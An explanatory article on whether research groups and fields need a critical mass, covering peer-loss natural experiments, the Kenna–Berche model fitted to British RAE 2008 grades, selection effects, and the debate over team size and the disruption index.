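# Critical mass, minimum viable field size and agglomeration effects in scientific research

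## What do critical mass and agglomeration mean in research?

Critical mass is the size below which a research group or a whole field supposedly produces little or dies out. The phrase comes from nuclear physics, where a lump of fissile material below a certain mass cannot sustain a chain reaction. It has long been used loosely for research. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) remarks that nobody had properly defined it, even as funding councils and universities gave it more weight. Minimum viable field size is the smallest number of researchers with whom a field can sustain itself and produce results. Agglomeration effect, a broader term from urban economics, means any change in a researcher's output that comes from the number of other researchers nearby or in the same field. Agglomeration effects can exist without any critical mass, so evidence for them is not evidence that a field needs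 a minimum number of people.

The difference matters to funders. Suppose a funder can pay ten more researchers to work in a field of either five people or five hundred. If a field needs fifteen people to get going, the ten will do far more good in the small one. If researchers are more productive when they have more colleagues, the large field looks better. If large fields merely attract better researchers, their size is no reason to choose them. Health funders face a similar choice between laboratories. *Economies of Scale and Scope in Publicly Funded Biomedical and Health Research* examines whether such research yields more per unit of cost when more of it happens in one location.

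The choice is still open in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Interpretability, usually counted as part of alignment, is research on which computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed agents are and how people could make them safe.

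### Four levels

"Size" can mean the number of authors on a paper or project (the team), researchers in one subject at one institution (the research group), researchers in one city or region (the place), or researchers anywhere who work on a shared set of questions (the field). People often treat these levels as interchangeable, but the evidence does not justify this.

*Faster alone vs. further together* (2026) examined about 1.5 million publications that responded to societal crises and found that impact rises with the logarithm of team size, so going from two authors to four adds as much as going from ten to twenty. This helps in planning a project, but it doesn't show how many projects a field should have, because even a field of five hundred people can work in pairs.

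The clearest evidence that losing peers has different effects at different levels comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union, after which 1,051 of its 12,224 active mathematicians emigrated. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran (2015) counted how many peers each remaining mathematician had lost from the same topics, department and circle of co-authors. When the share of peers leaving a mathematician's topics was ten percentage points higher, that mathematician published about 7 per cent more papers a year. Losing colleagues in the department had no consistent effect. Losing co-authors made no difference to the average mathematician, but those with the most distinguished co-authors (the top 5 per cent) published about 8 per cent less for every tenth of their co-authors who left.

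So the same exodus helped, hurt or had no effect, depending on which peers one counts. Borjas and Doran explain this pattern by two opposing effects. Researchers pass useful knowledge to one another without payment, which economists call a knowledge spillover, but they also compete for posts and journal pages. Competition had the larger effect among people who share a topic but never work together.

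A field that loses a tenth of its members and gains 7 per cent from each of the others still produces less in total, so the result does not show that small fields are better. The competition was also for resources that did not shrink when people left. In the economists' model, once posts and journal pages adjust to the number of people, the competitive effect disappears and only the spillover remains. A funder who pays ten new salaries adds resources along with people, but not permanent posts or space in journals, so the Soviet lesson may apply only in part.

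### Three shapes

Even at one level, "bigger is better" can describe quite different curves.

A threshold is a size at which the relation between people and output changes abruptly. Returns are increasing when each added person raises total output by more than the one before; this usually continues for a while and then levels off. Elasticity is constant when the percentage change in output that goes with a one per cent change in size is the same in small and large fields.

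Some elasticities describe output per person and others describe total output. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias (2024), in *The benefits and costs of agglomeration*, find an elasticity of 0.073 between the population of American metropolitan areas and income per head. Doubling the population therefore goes with about 5.2 per cent more income per head, since 2 to the power 0.073 is 1.052. The elasticity of total income is then 1.073. Returns are increasing at every size if the elasticity of the total is above 1, and diminishing if it is below 1.

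An invented example shows what hangs on the shape. Suppose a field of five hundred people produces fifty results a year, and suppose its output at other sizes follows one of these rules:

- **Threshold:** no results with fewer than 20 people; from 20 on, one result a year for every ten people.
- **Levelling off:** output per person grows in proportion to the size of the field until the field has 100 members, and then stays at a tenth of a result each.
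- **Constant elasticity:** total output has an elasticity of 1.1 in one version and 0.5 in another.

| Invented rule | Results a year with 5 people | With 15 | With 500 | With 510 | Gain when ten join the 5 | Gain when ten join the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 51 | 0 | 1 |
| Levelling off at 100 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 50 | 51 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Elasticity 1.1 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 50 | 51.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
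| Elasticity 0.5 | 5 | 8.7 | 50 | 50.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 |

Only the threshold gives a true minimum size. Under the levelling-off rule, a field of five produces one result in forty years. Someone who watched it for a decade would probably see no results and mistakenly conclude that it lacked critical mass, even though every recruit was raising output. With a real threshold, a sixteenth person adds nothing unless four more follow, so funding has no effect unless it brings the field up to the threshold. Adding ten people to a field of fifteen raises output from zero to two and a half results, while the same ten would achieve nothing in a field of five.

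With an elasticity of 1.1, the ten recruits add somewhat more output in the large field than in the small one, but with an elasticity of 0.5, they add about seven times as much in the small field as in the large one. Which elasticity applies therefore matters a great deal to the funder, even though neither implies a minimum field size.

Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, derive the value of 0.5 from a simple mathematical model of a field. Each of N researchers has a level of knowledge and acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. When a researcher with the highest level acts, they innovate and move up one level; when anyone else acts, they copy the leader. Just after an advance, one researcher is alone at the front, and others catch up one at a time until someone at the front acts again. The average wait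 between advances is about √(π/2N), so the front moves at a speed of about √(2N/π), and a community a hundred times larger advances only ten times faster. The rest of its effort goes into catching up. In a version where researchers do not know who is ahead and copy at random, the speed has an upper limit, however many researchers join.

This is a reason to take diminishing returns in large fields seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about small ones. Critical mass could not have appeared in the model, whether or not it exists in real fields, because a lone researcher in the model is always at the front and always innovates, with no instruments to pay for and no career to sustain.

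### Why numbers might help

Economists studied agglomeration in towns long before anyone studied it in laboratories. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), described districts in which a single trade had settled. The secrets of the trade were "as it were in the air", and children learned many of them unconsciously. Small specialised firms could afford expensive machinery because work for many neighbours kept it in use. Employers and skilled workers went where they expected to find each other. Duranton and Puga (2003), in *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies*, classify such benefits by mechanism as sharing, matching or learning.

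Their example of sharing is an ice rink. A thousand people can share one, but nobody can build a rink a thousandth of the usual size for private use. Shared facilities in research include telescopes, large computing clusters, journals and annual conferences. They are the most natural source of a real threshold, because a community too small to pay for one goes without. They also become crowded when too many people want to use them.

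Sharing need not produce a threshold, however. Duranton and Puga also work through a case in which producers share many small specialised suppliers, each with its own fixed cost of setting up. Every supplier ends up the same size, so doubling the workforce doubles the number of specialisms, and producers do better with more specialisms to draw on. Total output comes out as

Y = L^(1+ε),

where L is the number of workers and ε, which is greater than zero, measures the gain from variety. That is a constant elasticity above 1. There are fixed costs everywhere in this economy and no minimum size for the whole. One large indivisible thing makes a threshold; a great many small ones blur into a smooth curve. The smoothness does depend on treating the number of specialisms as a continuous quantity, which is harmless for a city. In a field of five, half a statistician is not much use, and the jumps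 may well be visible again.

Matching means that people in a larger pool are more likely to find a partner, and that the partner is more likely to be a good one. In research, the match may be between two collaborators, or between a problem and the one person who knows the right technique. Learning covers how people generate new knowledge, spread it and build it up. Neither has an obvious cut-off, since a few more people make a good match or a useful conversation slightly more likely.

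All these mechanisms make people cluster with others who do similar work, so we can't tell from clustering alone which of them is active. Funders would like to know because the remedies differ. If a field lacks a shared tool, the remedy is to build it, and ten more salaries may not help. If the problem is matching, a yearly meeting might do more than a new institute.

### Selection and natural experiments

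Selection could also explain any correlation between size and output. Good researchers may join large groups, and good groups may win the money to grow. *Academic research groups* (2015) describes this as "better becomes bigger". If selection alone explains the correlation, size reflects quality but does not cause it, and moving ten people into a large group would not change their productivity.

One remedy is to follow individuals. Bosquet and Combes (2017), in *Sorting and agglomeration economies in French economics departments*, found that the size of an economist's department helped explain some measures of publication, but not once they removed fixed differences between individuals by comparing each person with him- or herself. The presence of colleagues in the same speciality still mattered.

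Tracking researchers as they change universities does not fully isolate the effect of their environment, because people do not move at random moments. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (Yan and Ni, 2026) followed 11,535 American academics who changed university between 2011 and 2020. Movers published 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move than at their earlier baseline, but their output was already rising before they left. When Yan and Ni removed each person's earlier trend, the average difference shrank to about 3 per cent, and moves to more prestigious universities showed no lasting gain.

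Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which outside events change the size or membership of a group for reasons unrelated to its quality. The Soviet exodus is one, because anti-Semitism gave Jewish mathematicians stronger reasons to leave, and nobody who chose a topic or a co-author in the 1980s could have foreseen the collapse. The share of a mathematician's peers who were Jewish therefore predicts how many peers he or she would lose, and it does not depend on anyone's guess about which subjects had a future. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, used the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists in 1933 in the same way. He found no sign that physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany became less productive when they lost local colleagues, even very good ones.

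In France, a national contest determines where researchers work. Bosquet, Combes and colleagues (2022) used it in *Peer Effects in Academic Research* to show that academics do benefit from colleagues, provided the peer groups are defined precisely by speciality, gender and age. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (2026) examined the same question with the entire university as the peer group and found no robust effect, so the level of analysis again matters. These experiments are limited as evidence on the ten-person question because they all concern established disciplines, and none starts from a field of five researchers.

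Chance alone can also make larger groups look more productive per person. Scientific output is very unequal. Under Price's law, an old rule of thumb, half of a community's output comes from the square root of its number of members, which would be ten people in a hundred. A small group usually has no star, so its average is low, while a large group probably has one. Average output then rises with size even if working together makes no one more productive. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias give the condition for this illusion when output follows a lognormal distribution. It arises if ln(N) is below σ²/2, where N is the number of people in the group and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of individual output. If σ is 3, that includes every group of fewer than ninety people. Many research groups and some whole fields are that small, while most cities are well above the threshold.

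### What counts as output

All of this assumes that someone can measure output, and the usual measures have faults that bear directly on size.

Counting papers is easy, but it gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. A five-author paper is also counted five times unless the analyst divides the credit among the authors, as careful studies do. Nunn and colleagues point out that the number of papers published each year has grown exponentially for a century, while measures of knowledge based on citation networks have grown more slowly.

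Citations give some indication of how much a paper is used, but they also depend on how many people are around to cite it. A paper in a field of five people has four others who might cite it, while one in a field of five hundred has 499, so raw citation counts will show a benefit of field size even where none exists. Citation impact and the number of papers published can also change in opposite directions. Full professors in Yan and Ni's data published 4 to 5 per cent less after a move, while the citation impact of their work rose by 25 to 35 per cent.

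In peer assessment, experts read and grade the work, so they can recognise a good paper that few have cited. But they generally know whose work they are reading, and may grade a department more highly partly because it is large and famous. The choice of measure can also affect whether a study finds a critical mass. *Academic research groups* reports that several analyses of citation counts found no evidence for critical mass in research groups, whereas the model of Kenna and Berche, discussed in the next section, contains critical masses, including a size beyond which the gains from growth slow down.

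Prizes identify the discoveries that people care about most, but they are too rare for most statistical analyses, and a field of five researchers is unlikely to have a prize of its own. They also often come decades after the discovery and go to a few individuals for what may have been the work of many.

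## Does a research group need a minimum number of members?

The answer affects how much research money British universities receive. The state funds their research partly according to the grades that expert panels give their work every few years. In November 2009 the government's *Higher Ambitions* framework proposed "concentrating research funding where needed to secure critical mass and impact". Aston and Shutt (2009) responded in *Concentration and diversity* on behalf of the University Alliance, a lobby group of universities with mostly smaller departments. They pointed out that four universities already received 32 per cent of the quality-related grant and 25 received about three quarters of it. They accepted concentration that resulted from rewarding good work but objected to rewarding size itself.

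Harrison (2009), in *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?*, recognised the argument for critical mass from Soviet history. Officials who funded aircraft-engine research there in the 1930s and 1940s first spread their money over many projects. When costs rose but results did not improve, they called for bigger projects and cut the number. The remaining projects then behaved like monopolies, competition came back into favour, and the cycle began again. Harrison predicted in 2003 that Britain would repeat this cycle. He treated the existence and size of critical mass as a factual question and said he did not know the answer.

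Ralph Kenna and Bertrand Berche, two statistical physicists, tried to answer it with a model and the grades from a national assessment.

### A model of colleagues in pairs

Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, start from the idea that a group is worth more than the sum of its members, because colleagues help each other. Let *a* be the average strength of one member. This takes in ability, teaching load, equipment and collaborators elsewhere. Let *b* be what the average pair of colleagues adds by working and talking together. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

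S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2.

Four people make six pairs and eight people make 28, so the second term soon outgrows the first. Dividing by N gives strength per head, which Kenna and Berche call quality:

s = (a − b/2) + (b/2)N.

On a graph of quality against size, this is a straight line that rises with every recruit.

Nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues, so at some size Nc, the upper critical mass, the group starts to split into subgroups with an average of αNc members, where α is a constant. Each person then has αNc − 1 close colleagues, however large the whole group becomes. Quality can still rise through exchange between subgroups, but more slowly. If β is the strength of that exchange, the slope of the line beyond Nc is β/(2α²Nc²). Because Nc is squared in the denominator, the line should be almost flat in subjects where Nc is large.

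The fitted slopes roughly agree. In a companion paper, *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010), Kenna and Berche report that each extra person beyond Nc goes with 0.05 points of quality in physics, where Nc is about 25, and 0.3 points in applied mathematics, where it is 12.5. Chemistry and business studies fit less well, because quality keeps rising beyond Nc even though Nc is large in both.

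### Two straight lines through the 2008 grades

The grades come from the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) of 2008. Universities entered up to four pieces of work for each researcher, and panels graded them from "unclassified" to 4* (world-leading). Kenna and Berche turned the grades into a score out of 100 with the formula the English funding council used to allocate money. The formula adds the percentage of work at 4*, three sevenths of the percentage at 3* and one seventh of the percentage at 2*. A group with half its work at 4* and half at 3* scores about 71.

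A "group" here is everyone a university entered in one subject. It is not a laboratory, and its members may work on different problems. Most of them are permanent staff who lead projects, so a group of twelve may employ many more people.

For each subject, Kenna and Berche fitted two straight lines that meet at Nc, a point they estimated from the data. They call half of Nc the critical mass, Nk. The table lists some of their values. The figure for statistics comes from *Statistics of statisticians*, a later paper by the same two physicists. The last column shows how much of the variation between groups' scores the lines account for.

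| Subject | Groups | Critical mass Nk | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or fewer | 29% (one line) |
| French, German, Dutch and Scandinavian languages | 62 | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 50% |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 29 | 9 ± 3 | 60% |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 50% |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% |
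| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |
| English language and literature | 87 | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 74% |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18.1 ± 6.4 | 62% |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% |
| Business and management | 90 | 23.8 ± 3.8 | 60% |
| Computer science | 81 | 5.6 ± 2.4, 16.3 ± 4.3 or 24.6 ± 5.0 | 41%, 43% or 45% |

Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. No British chemistry group had fewer than ten members, so the lower line is based on little data, and a single straight line fits chemistry about as well. In computer science, three breakpoints fit the data almost equally well. Kenna and Berche suspect that the name covers several disciplines with different habits, but three candidates could also mean that there is no real breakpoint. They left out engineering because they saw no clear pattern in it.

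Pure mathematics shows no breakpoint either. The smallest group studied had four members, so the authors infer that Nc is four or less and Nk is two or less. This suggests that some theorists need very few colleagues nearby.

The oddest entry is English literature, which has a critical mass of 32, compared with 25 for physics, although literary scholars are the usual example of people who work alone. In Times Higher Education's *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?*, Kenna attributed the gap between mathematics and physics to experiments, which often take many people. He declined to guess about subjects he did not know. But if Nc measures how many colleagues a person can usefully work with, it is hard to see why it should be higher in English than in physics.

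### Why the critical mass is half of Nc

The lower critical mass follows from the two lines by algebra. Write the lower line as s = a₁ + b₁N and the upper one as s = a₂ + b₂N. They meet where the two are equal, so

Nc = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂).

Total strength is quality times headcount, or a₁N + b₁N² on the lower line. One more person therefore adds about a₁ + 2b₁N there, and about a₂ + 2b₂N on the upper line. The first is larger than the second when

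N > (a₂ − a₁)/2(b₁ − b₂) = Nc/2.

Kenna and Berche estimated a breakpoint of 12.5 for applied mathematics and halved it to get a critical mass of 6.2 members. The factor of two comes from differentiating N², so it would be the same whatever the data. Nobody observed a change in groups of that size.

For applied mathematics, *Statistics of statisticians* gives the quality of smaller groups as about s = 5 + 2.5N, where N is the number of members. If quality stays flat from 12.5 members on, every larger group has a quality of 36.25, and each additional member adds 36.25 to the group's total strength.

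| Group | Quality before | Total before | Quality after one joins | Total after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | 15 | 60 | 17.5 | 87.5 | 27.5 |
| 10 people | 30 | 300 | 32.5 | 357.5 | 57.5 |
| Large group | 36.25 | – | 36.25 | – | 36.25 |

So a funder with one salary to give should choose the group of ten first, a large group second, and the group of four last. The group of four is not failing, though, since its average quality rises when a fifth person joins, and even a lone mathematician scores 7.5. In the terms of the previous section, the curve shows increasing returns and then levels off, with no threshold.

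The ranking also changes with the number of salaries funded. Five recruits would raise the total for the group of four from 60 to 247.5, a gain of 37.5 per recruit, which is slightly more than each would add to a large group. A group below the critical mass can therefore be a good investment if the funder adds enough people at once.

It is less clear that medium-sized groups deserve priority over very large ones, because the upper line in applied mathematics is not flat. The formula for Nk compares both lines at the same N, which causes no error when the upper line is level. But with the fitted slope of 0.3, the next recruit to a group of forty adds about 57 points, almost exactly what one would add to the group of ten. The margins of error on that line are wide, so either recruit could actually add more.

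Kenna and Berche nevertheless describe Nk as the size below which a group is vulnerable to extinction. The 2008 grades cannot support this because they cover a single point in time and so do not show whether groups survived. Physics even had a group with one member. Kenna and Berche suggest that small chemistry groups are missing because they had already "petered out", but they did not trace any group that closed. They also cite a study of co-authorship in condensed matter physics in which teams with more than about twenty members differed from smaller ones in how long they lasted, but twenty is close to the upper critical mass for physics, not the lower.

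By 2015 they were more careful. In *Academic research groups*, written with two colleagues, they call the critical mass "not directly perceptible or measurable" and deny that there is a size below which high-quality research is impossible. The Russell Group, which represents large research universities, had already taken the numbers for thresholds. In 2012 it cited the work as evidence of "maximum and minimum thresholds for group size", according to *Changing research policy*, Coventry University's account of the influence of Kenna's research.

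The physicists themselves instead recommended strengthening medium-sized groups, because growth past the upper critical mass, Nc, does little for quality. Their paper *Concentration versus dispersion of research resources* (2010) uses this threshold to explain why the Russell Group's research was of about the same quality as that of the 1994 Group, whose universities and teams were smaller.

### Does size make a group better?

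All of this assumes that having colleagues causes the slope of the lower line. The University Alliance's consultants looked at eight subjects in the same assessment and concluded that quality makes units grow. Their report, *Funding research excellence* (2011), shows that small units range from poor to excellent, while poor large units are rare. The consultants attribute this to selection, because good small units grow and poor large ones lose money and shrink. This conclusion suited the Alliance, whose members stood to lose from concentration. But the consultants concede that quality rises with size most clearly among the smaller units and that a true critical mass may exist, though it is probably small.

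In Kenna and Berche's own data, scores vary among groups of similar size. Among statistics groups, the four with five members or fewer all scored between 19 and 23. Those with seven to eleven members scored from 23 at Salford to 46 at Leeds, and Leeds did better than Southampton, which had 29 people. The largest entry, a joint one from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt with 30 people, scored only 31. Kenna and Berche removed it from their fit because it was not one cohesive group. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of working together, but the case also suggests that merging departments on paper may not improve quality.

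Kenna and Berche accept that selection plays a part, but do not think it is the main cause. They argue that if it were, quality should keep rising with size until it reached the maximum score, but instead it levels off.

This is not enough, because selection can also produce a plateau. Suppose that half of all new groups are good and score 40, half are poor and score 10, and colleagues have no effect on each other's work. Good groups win money and grow, while poor ones mostly stay small and never exceed twelve members. The average score among the smallest groups is 25. It rises with group size as poor groups become rarer, reaches 40 at twelve members and stays there. Two straight lines would fit these groups quite well and give a "critical mass" of six.

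The levelling-off also appears among whole universities, where the physicists' mechanism can hardly be responsible because nobody has thousands of close colleagues. Times Higher Education reported an analysis by a Professor Whiteley in which RAE scores rose with size among small institutions but hardly at all beyond about 7,500 staff.

It is also uncertain whether a breakpoint exists. In most subjects, Kenna and Berche's statistical test favours two lines over a single straight line, but a gradually bending curve is a stronger alternative. *Statistics of statisticians* reports fits for several such curves. In applied mathematics, a logarithmic curve explains 72.8 per cent of the variation, while the two lines explain 74.2 per cent with one more adjustable number. If the curve is right, there is no Nc, and so no critical mass defined as half of it. Kenna and Berche prefer the lines because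 they can interpret them as the effect of collaboration, and they say they know of no way to derive a critical mass from the other curves. The critical mass is therefore largely a result of their choice of model.

The assessors may also have favoured large groups. *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010), another paper by Kenna and Berche, reports that panels in mathematics and computing based 70 per cent of the grade on the work, 20 per cent on the research environment and 10 per cent on esteem, such as prizes and keynote lectures. "Environment" covered research income, facilities, seminars and doctoral students, all of which are easier for a big department to display. Kenna and Berche reply, as they do to selection, that such a bias would make scores rise steadily without a break. But the advantage could level off, since a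 panel would presumably not keep raising a department's grade for a fifth or sixth good seminar series.

Toivanen and Waterson (2013) provide better evidence that size has some effect of its own. Using science results from the 1996, 2001 and 2008 rounds of the exercise, they found that larger departments had a positive effect on average quality beyond the contribution of their individual members. This makes it unlikely that selection explains everything. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the natural experiments in the previous section, in which scientists who lost local colleagues mostly remained as productive as before.

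The next British assessment, in 2014, was less suitable for checking the critical masses because it reduced 67 subjects to 36. For instance, it combined applied mathematics with pure mathematics and statistics. Kenna, Berche and their colleagues gave this as their reason for continuing to use the 2008 data in *Academic research groups*.

The causal question also matters for judging individuals fairly. According to Coventry University, France's national universities council began to consider group size when assessing physicists. This corrects an injustice to people in small groups if colleagues raise each other's quality, but it is unwarranted if good researchers simply gather in large groups, because then being in a small group did not put anyone at a disadvantage.

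### Older reviews and other measures

Researchers had counted the output of groups for decades before anyone fitted these lines. Cohen (1991), in *Size, age and productivity of scientific and technical research groups*, reviewed a varied set of studies and concluded that output is proportional to group size, so large and small groups produce the same amount per head. He found no reliable evidence of a best size.

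A 2003 review by von Tunzelmann and colleagues at SPRU, the science policy unit of the University of Sussex, reported that the threshold in some fields "hovers around six to eight people" (quoted in Schubert, 2013, *Are there scale economies in scientific production?*). The reviewers added that no comprehensive picture had emerged, and that groups of sufficient size did well regardless of their department's size. Schubert also mentions a study of eighty laboratories at Louis Pasteur University that came to similar conclusions, and other studies that found output proportional to inputs. The six to eight people are members of working groups within departments, so the number does not confirm the 6.2 for applied mathematics, which includes everyone a university entered in the subject.

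Citation studies give less support to the idea of a threshold. Aston and Shutt quote a 2000 University of Leeds study for the English funding council, which found that in most sciences, departments that published more also had a higher citation impact. The relationship was continuous, and the researchers could identify no size at which performance suddenly changed. In mathematics, the number of papers accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in impact. Because the Leeds team measured size by the number of papers, these results do not translate directly into numbers of people.

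Studies of papers per head often find no benefit from size, or even a loss:

- In the University Alliance report, productivity had no significant correlation with size and was often highest near the median.
- *Is bigger necessarily better for environmental research?* found that output per scientist fell as research sites grew.
- *Research groups* cites an analysis of American laboratories with grants from the National Institutes of Health. The number of papers and the standing of the journals both rose with funding up to about $750,000 a year and then declined.

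These findings need not contradict the RAE results. The panels saw at most four works per person, so a group gained nothing by publishing more. Larger groups may produce better work without producing more of it. In *How does size matter for science?*, Horta and Lacy (2011) found a similar pattern. The size of a research unit made no difference to its members' total output, but members of larger units published more internationally.

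Citation counts should reflect improvements in quality, but they measure it imprecisely. *Academic research groups* reports a correlation of only 0.48 in physics between a group's citation impact and the panel's rating of its quality. Citation counts could easily fail to show a size threshold in expert-judged quality, or a slight, gradual rise in quality with group size.

In his own study, Schubert surveyed German research groups in three fields and counted several kinds of output together, which avoided having to choose a single measure. He estimated the most that a group could produce with given resources, once with a method that rules out increasing returns and once with a method that allows them. The difference between the results pointed to increasing returns at some sizes and at least constant returns elsewhere. Some of the groups were therefore too small to make the best use of their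 resources, although his method does not identify a size below which a group cannot work.

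## Do large or small teams make more important discoveries?

The members of a department rarely all write a paper together, so we can infer little about the best size for a project from the best size for a department. Projects are easier to study because every paper lists its authors.

Teams have grown in nearly every subject. The average science and engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. *Synergy, not size* (Zheng and Hou, 2025) reports that the average for physics rose from 1.66 authors in 1960 to 7.95 in 2020. Big machines explain some of this growth, but social scientists rarely need them, and the share of their papers written by teams still rose from 17.5 per cent in 1955 to 51.5 per cent in 2000.

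Team papers also attract more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as single-author papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, single authors were more likely than teams to write one of the most cited papers, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single-author paper to reach a thousand citations.

But citation counts do not distinguish papers that open a new line of research from papers that improve an existing one, and a team could be good at producing one kind of paper and bad at producing the other.

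### The disruption index

Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, which *Nature* published in 2019, tried to separate the two in more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They call a paper disruptive if later authors cite it without the work it built on, and developmental if later authors cite both. The disruption index of a paper is

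D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite it and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite a reference but not the paper itself. The index runs from −1 (developmental) to 1 (disruptive).

If 20 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite it along with at least one reference, and 70 cite only the references, its disruption index is (20 − 10)/100, or 0.10, which is high. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) found in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the typical paper has a reference with 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. The number of later papers that cite only the references is then enormous, so the index is almost zero. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is a rare exception, with a score of 0.96.

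Wu, Wang and Evans found that work becomes steadily less disruptive as teams grow. In an earlier version, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), they reported that single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5 per cent for citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, and their own work took longer to be recognised.

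Selection explains part of the pattern, since different people and topics suit different team sizes. But nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for each paper's content. The main exceptions to the pattern were engineering and computing, where researchers publish much of their work at conferences that the database leaves out.

Funding small teams may not lead to more disruptive research. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from large government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams.

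### Why longer reference lists lower the score

Suppose the invented paper had cited more of the background literature, but its content and the thirty papers that cite it were the same.

| References in the paper | Cite it alone (F) | Cite it and a reference (B) | Cite only a reference (R) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 8 | 22 | 270 | −0.05 |
| 40 | 5 | 25 | 1,970 | −0.01 |

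The more references this paper has, the more likely a later paper that cites it is to cite one of them too. That later paper then counts in B instead of F, which lowers the index. Each added reference also adds its own citing papers to R. Because F − B must stay between −30 and 30, the index eventually moves towards zero as R grows.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) tested this in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, using articles published in *PNAS* between 2011 and 2015. Articles in a longer, online-only format had 57 references on average, compared with 41 for the others, but similar team sizes and citation counts. Their disruption scores were closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

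### Huang and Xie's reversal

If large teams write longer reference lists, they will look less disruptive even if they are not. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that this effect explains most of Wu, Wang and Evans's finding that large teams are less disruptive. Huang and Xie started from about 60 million publications and analysed the 47 million with at least five references and one citation.

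In these data the average index turns negative at about 11 references, reaches its lowest point at about 30, and then stays near zero. Huang and Xie shuffled which papers cite which, while keeping each paper's number of references and citations almost exactly the same. The shuffling removes any real information about disruption, but about 85 per cent of the fall remained.

They then deleted references at random from team papers until each team size had the same distribution of reference counts as single authors. When they recalculated the index, it rose with team size. The reversal appeared whether they counted citations for two years, for thirty, or without limit. The longer periods matter because Wu's group had attributed an earlier contrary result to counting citations for too short a time. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) showed that,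 in Petersen's model, large teams score higher than small ones after five years of citations but lower after ten years or more.

Random deletion is a crude method, however. If a list of thirty references is cut to ten at random, the remaining ten are not the ten that an author would have chosen, and the deleted ones may include the predecessor that everyone else cites. Deleting it raises the scores of team papers only. Huang and Xie accept that deletion changes which predecessors remain, and they treat the exercise as a diagnosis of the index.

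Large teams do not always cite more references, either. In the 1980s, single authors averaged 24.7 references and teams of ten or more averaged 22.3. In the 2010s, single authors averaged 35.8, teams of four 34.7, and teams of ten or more 43.1. The bias must therefore come largely from the many single-author papers with very short reference lists, where the index is highest.

Their second method, the one-reference index, avoids deletion. It applies the formula to a paper and a single reference, repeats this for other references, and averages the scores. By this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The increase with team size appears in all four broad areas of science and in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s.

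To check the new measure, Huang and Xie used six sets of recognised breakthroughs: papers behind Nobel Prizes, Turing Awards in computing and Lasker Awards in medicine, "test of time" papers from computing conferences, milestones chosen by the *Physical Review* journals, and *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year. They measured how often a recognised paper scores higher than an ordinary one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The figure was between 0.94 and 0.98 on every set for the one-reference index, compared with 0.26 to 0.79 for the original index.

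Nobel Prize-winning papers have an average of 6.45 authors, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same area and decade.

### The reply

Lingfei Wu and two co-authors replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026). Their example is a 1995 paper that won a Nobel Prize. Davis and colleagues had used sodium to make a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state in which very cold atoms behave as one, just after another team made one with rubidium. The sodium paper extended that discovery. Its original index is −0.55, and its one-reference score is +0.61.

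The reason is that references cited much less than the paper itself necessarily score high. If a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 150, at most 150 later papers can cite both, so the score for that reference cannot fall below 0.70. Most reference lists contain many such references, and in a plain average they outweigh the one predecessor that matters. Of 107 Nobel papers that the original index classes as developmental, the new one classes 106 as disruptive.

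Lin and colleagues give scores of −0.59, −0.04, +0.89 and +0.96 for four of the sodium paper's references. These scores average about +0.3, or about −0.3 when weighted by how often other papers cite each reference. Huang and Xie also define a weighted version of their index, but their main results use the unweighted one.

The same arithmetic weakens the evidence from the six benchmarks. If the paper had only 200 citations, its score for the reference with 150 could be as low as −0.5. A highly cited paper therefore tends to get a high one-reference score whether or not it displaced anything. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams are both highly cited, so citations alone might explain both the score's success on the benchmarks and its rise with team size. Huang and Xie show that the length of the reference list cannot identify the prize-winners, but comparing papers with equal citation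 counts would be a better test.

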